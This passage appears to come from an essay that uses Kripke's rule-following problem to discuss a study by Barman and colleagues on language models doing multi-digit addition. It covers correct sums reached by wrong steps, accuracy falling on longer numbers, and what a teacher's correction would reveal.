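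Those 66 correct sums with incorrect steps illustrate acting in accord with a rule without following it. The model gave the answer the procedure requires, but evidently didn't carry out the procedure correctly. It might still have been following another rule for addition. A shopkeeper who adds quickly in her head may get an unfamiliar written method wrong and still know how to add. She may also make more mistakes with longer numbers. Barman and colleagues allow for some decline in accuracy as numbers get longer, but argue that a sharp collapse suggests a model has learned patterns tied to the sizes of number it has seen.

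The ten open models tested included several small ones and none of the strongest of 2026, so their scores are weak evidence of what the best models can do. A perfect score would not solve Kripke's problem either, because applying a formula to another laboratory is one more finite performance.

Barman and colleagues mention Kripke's own answer, that a community's continuing practice of correction makes one way of going on correct. They point out that a model in a test faces only a fixed list of questions and answers. A teacher can do more than mark the answers. If the model carries a 1 wrongly in the third column of a sum, she can point to that column without giving the answer. A pupil who understands the procedure will see that the columns to the left may also be wrong and work through them again, while one who has only learned what corrected sums look like may change only the digit in that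 column.
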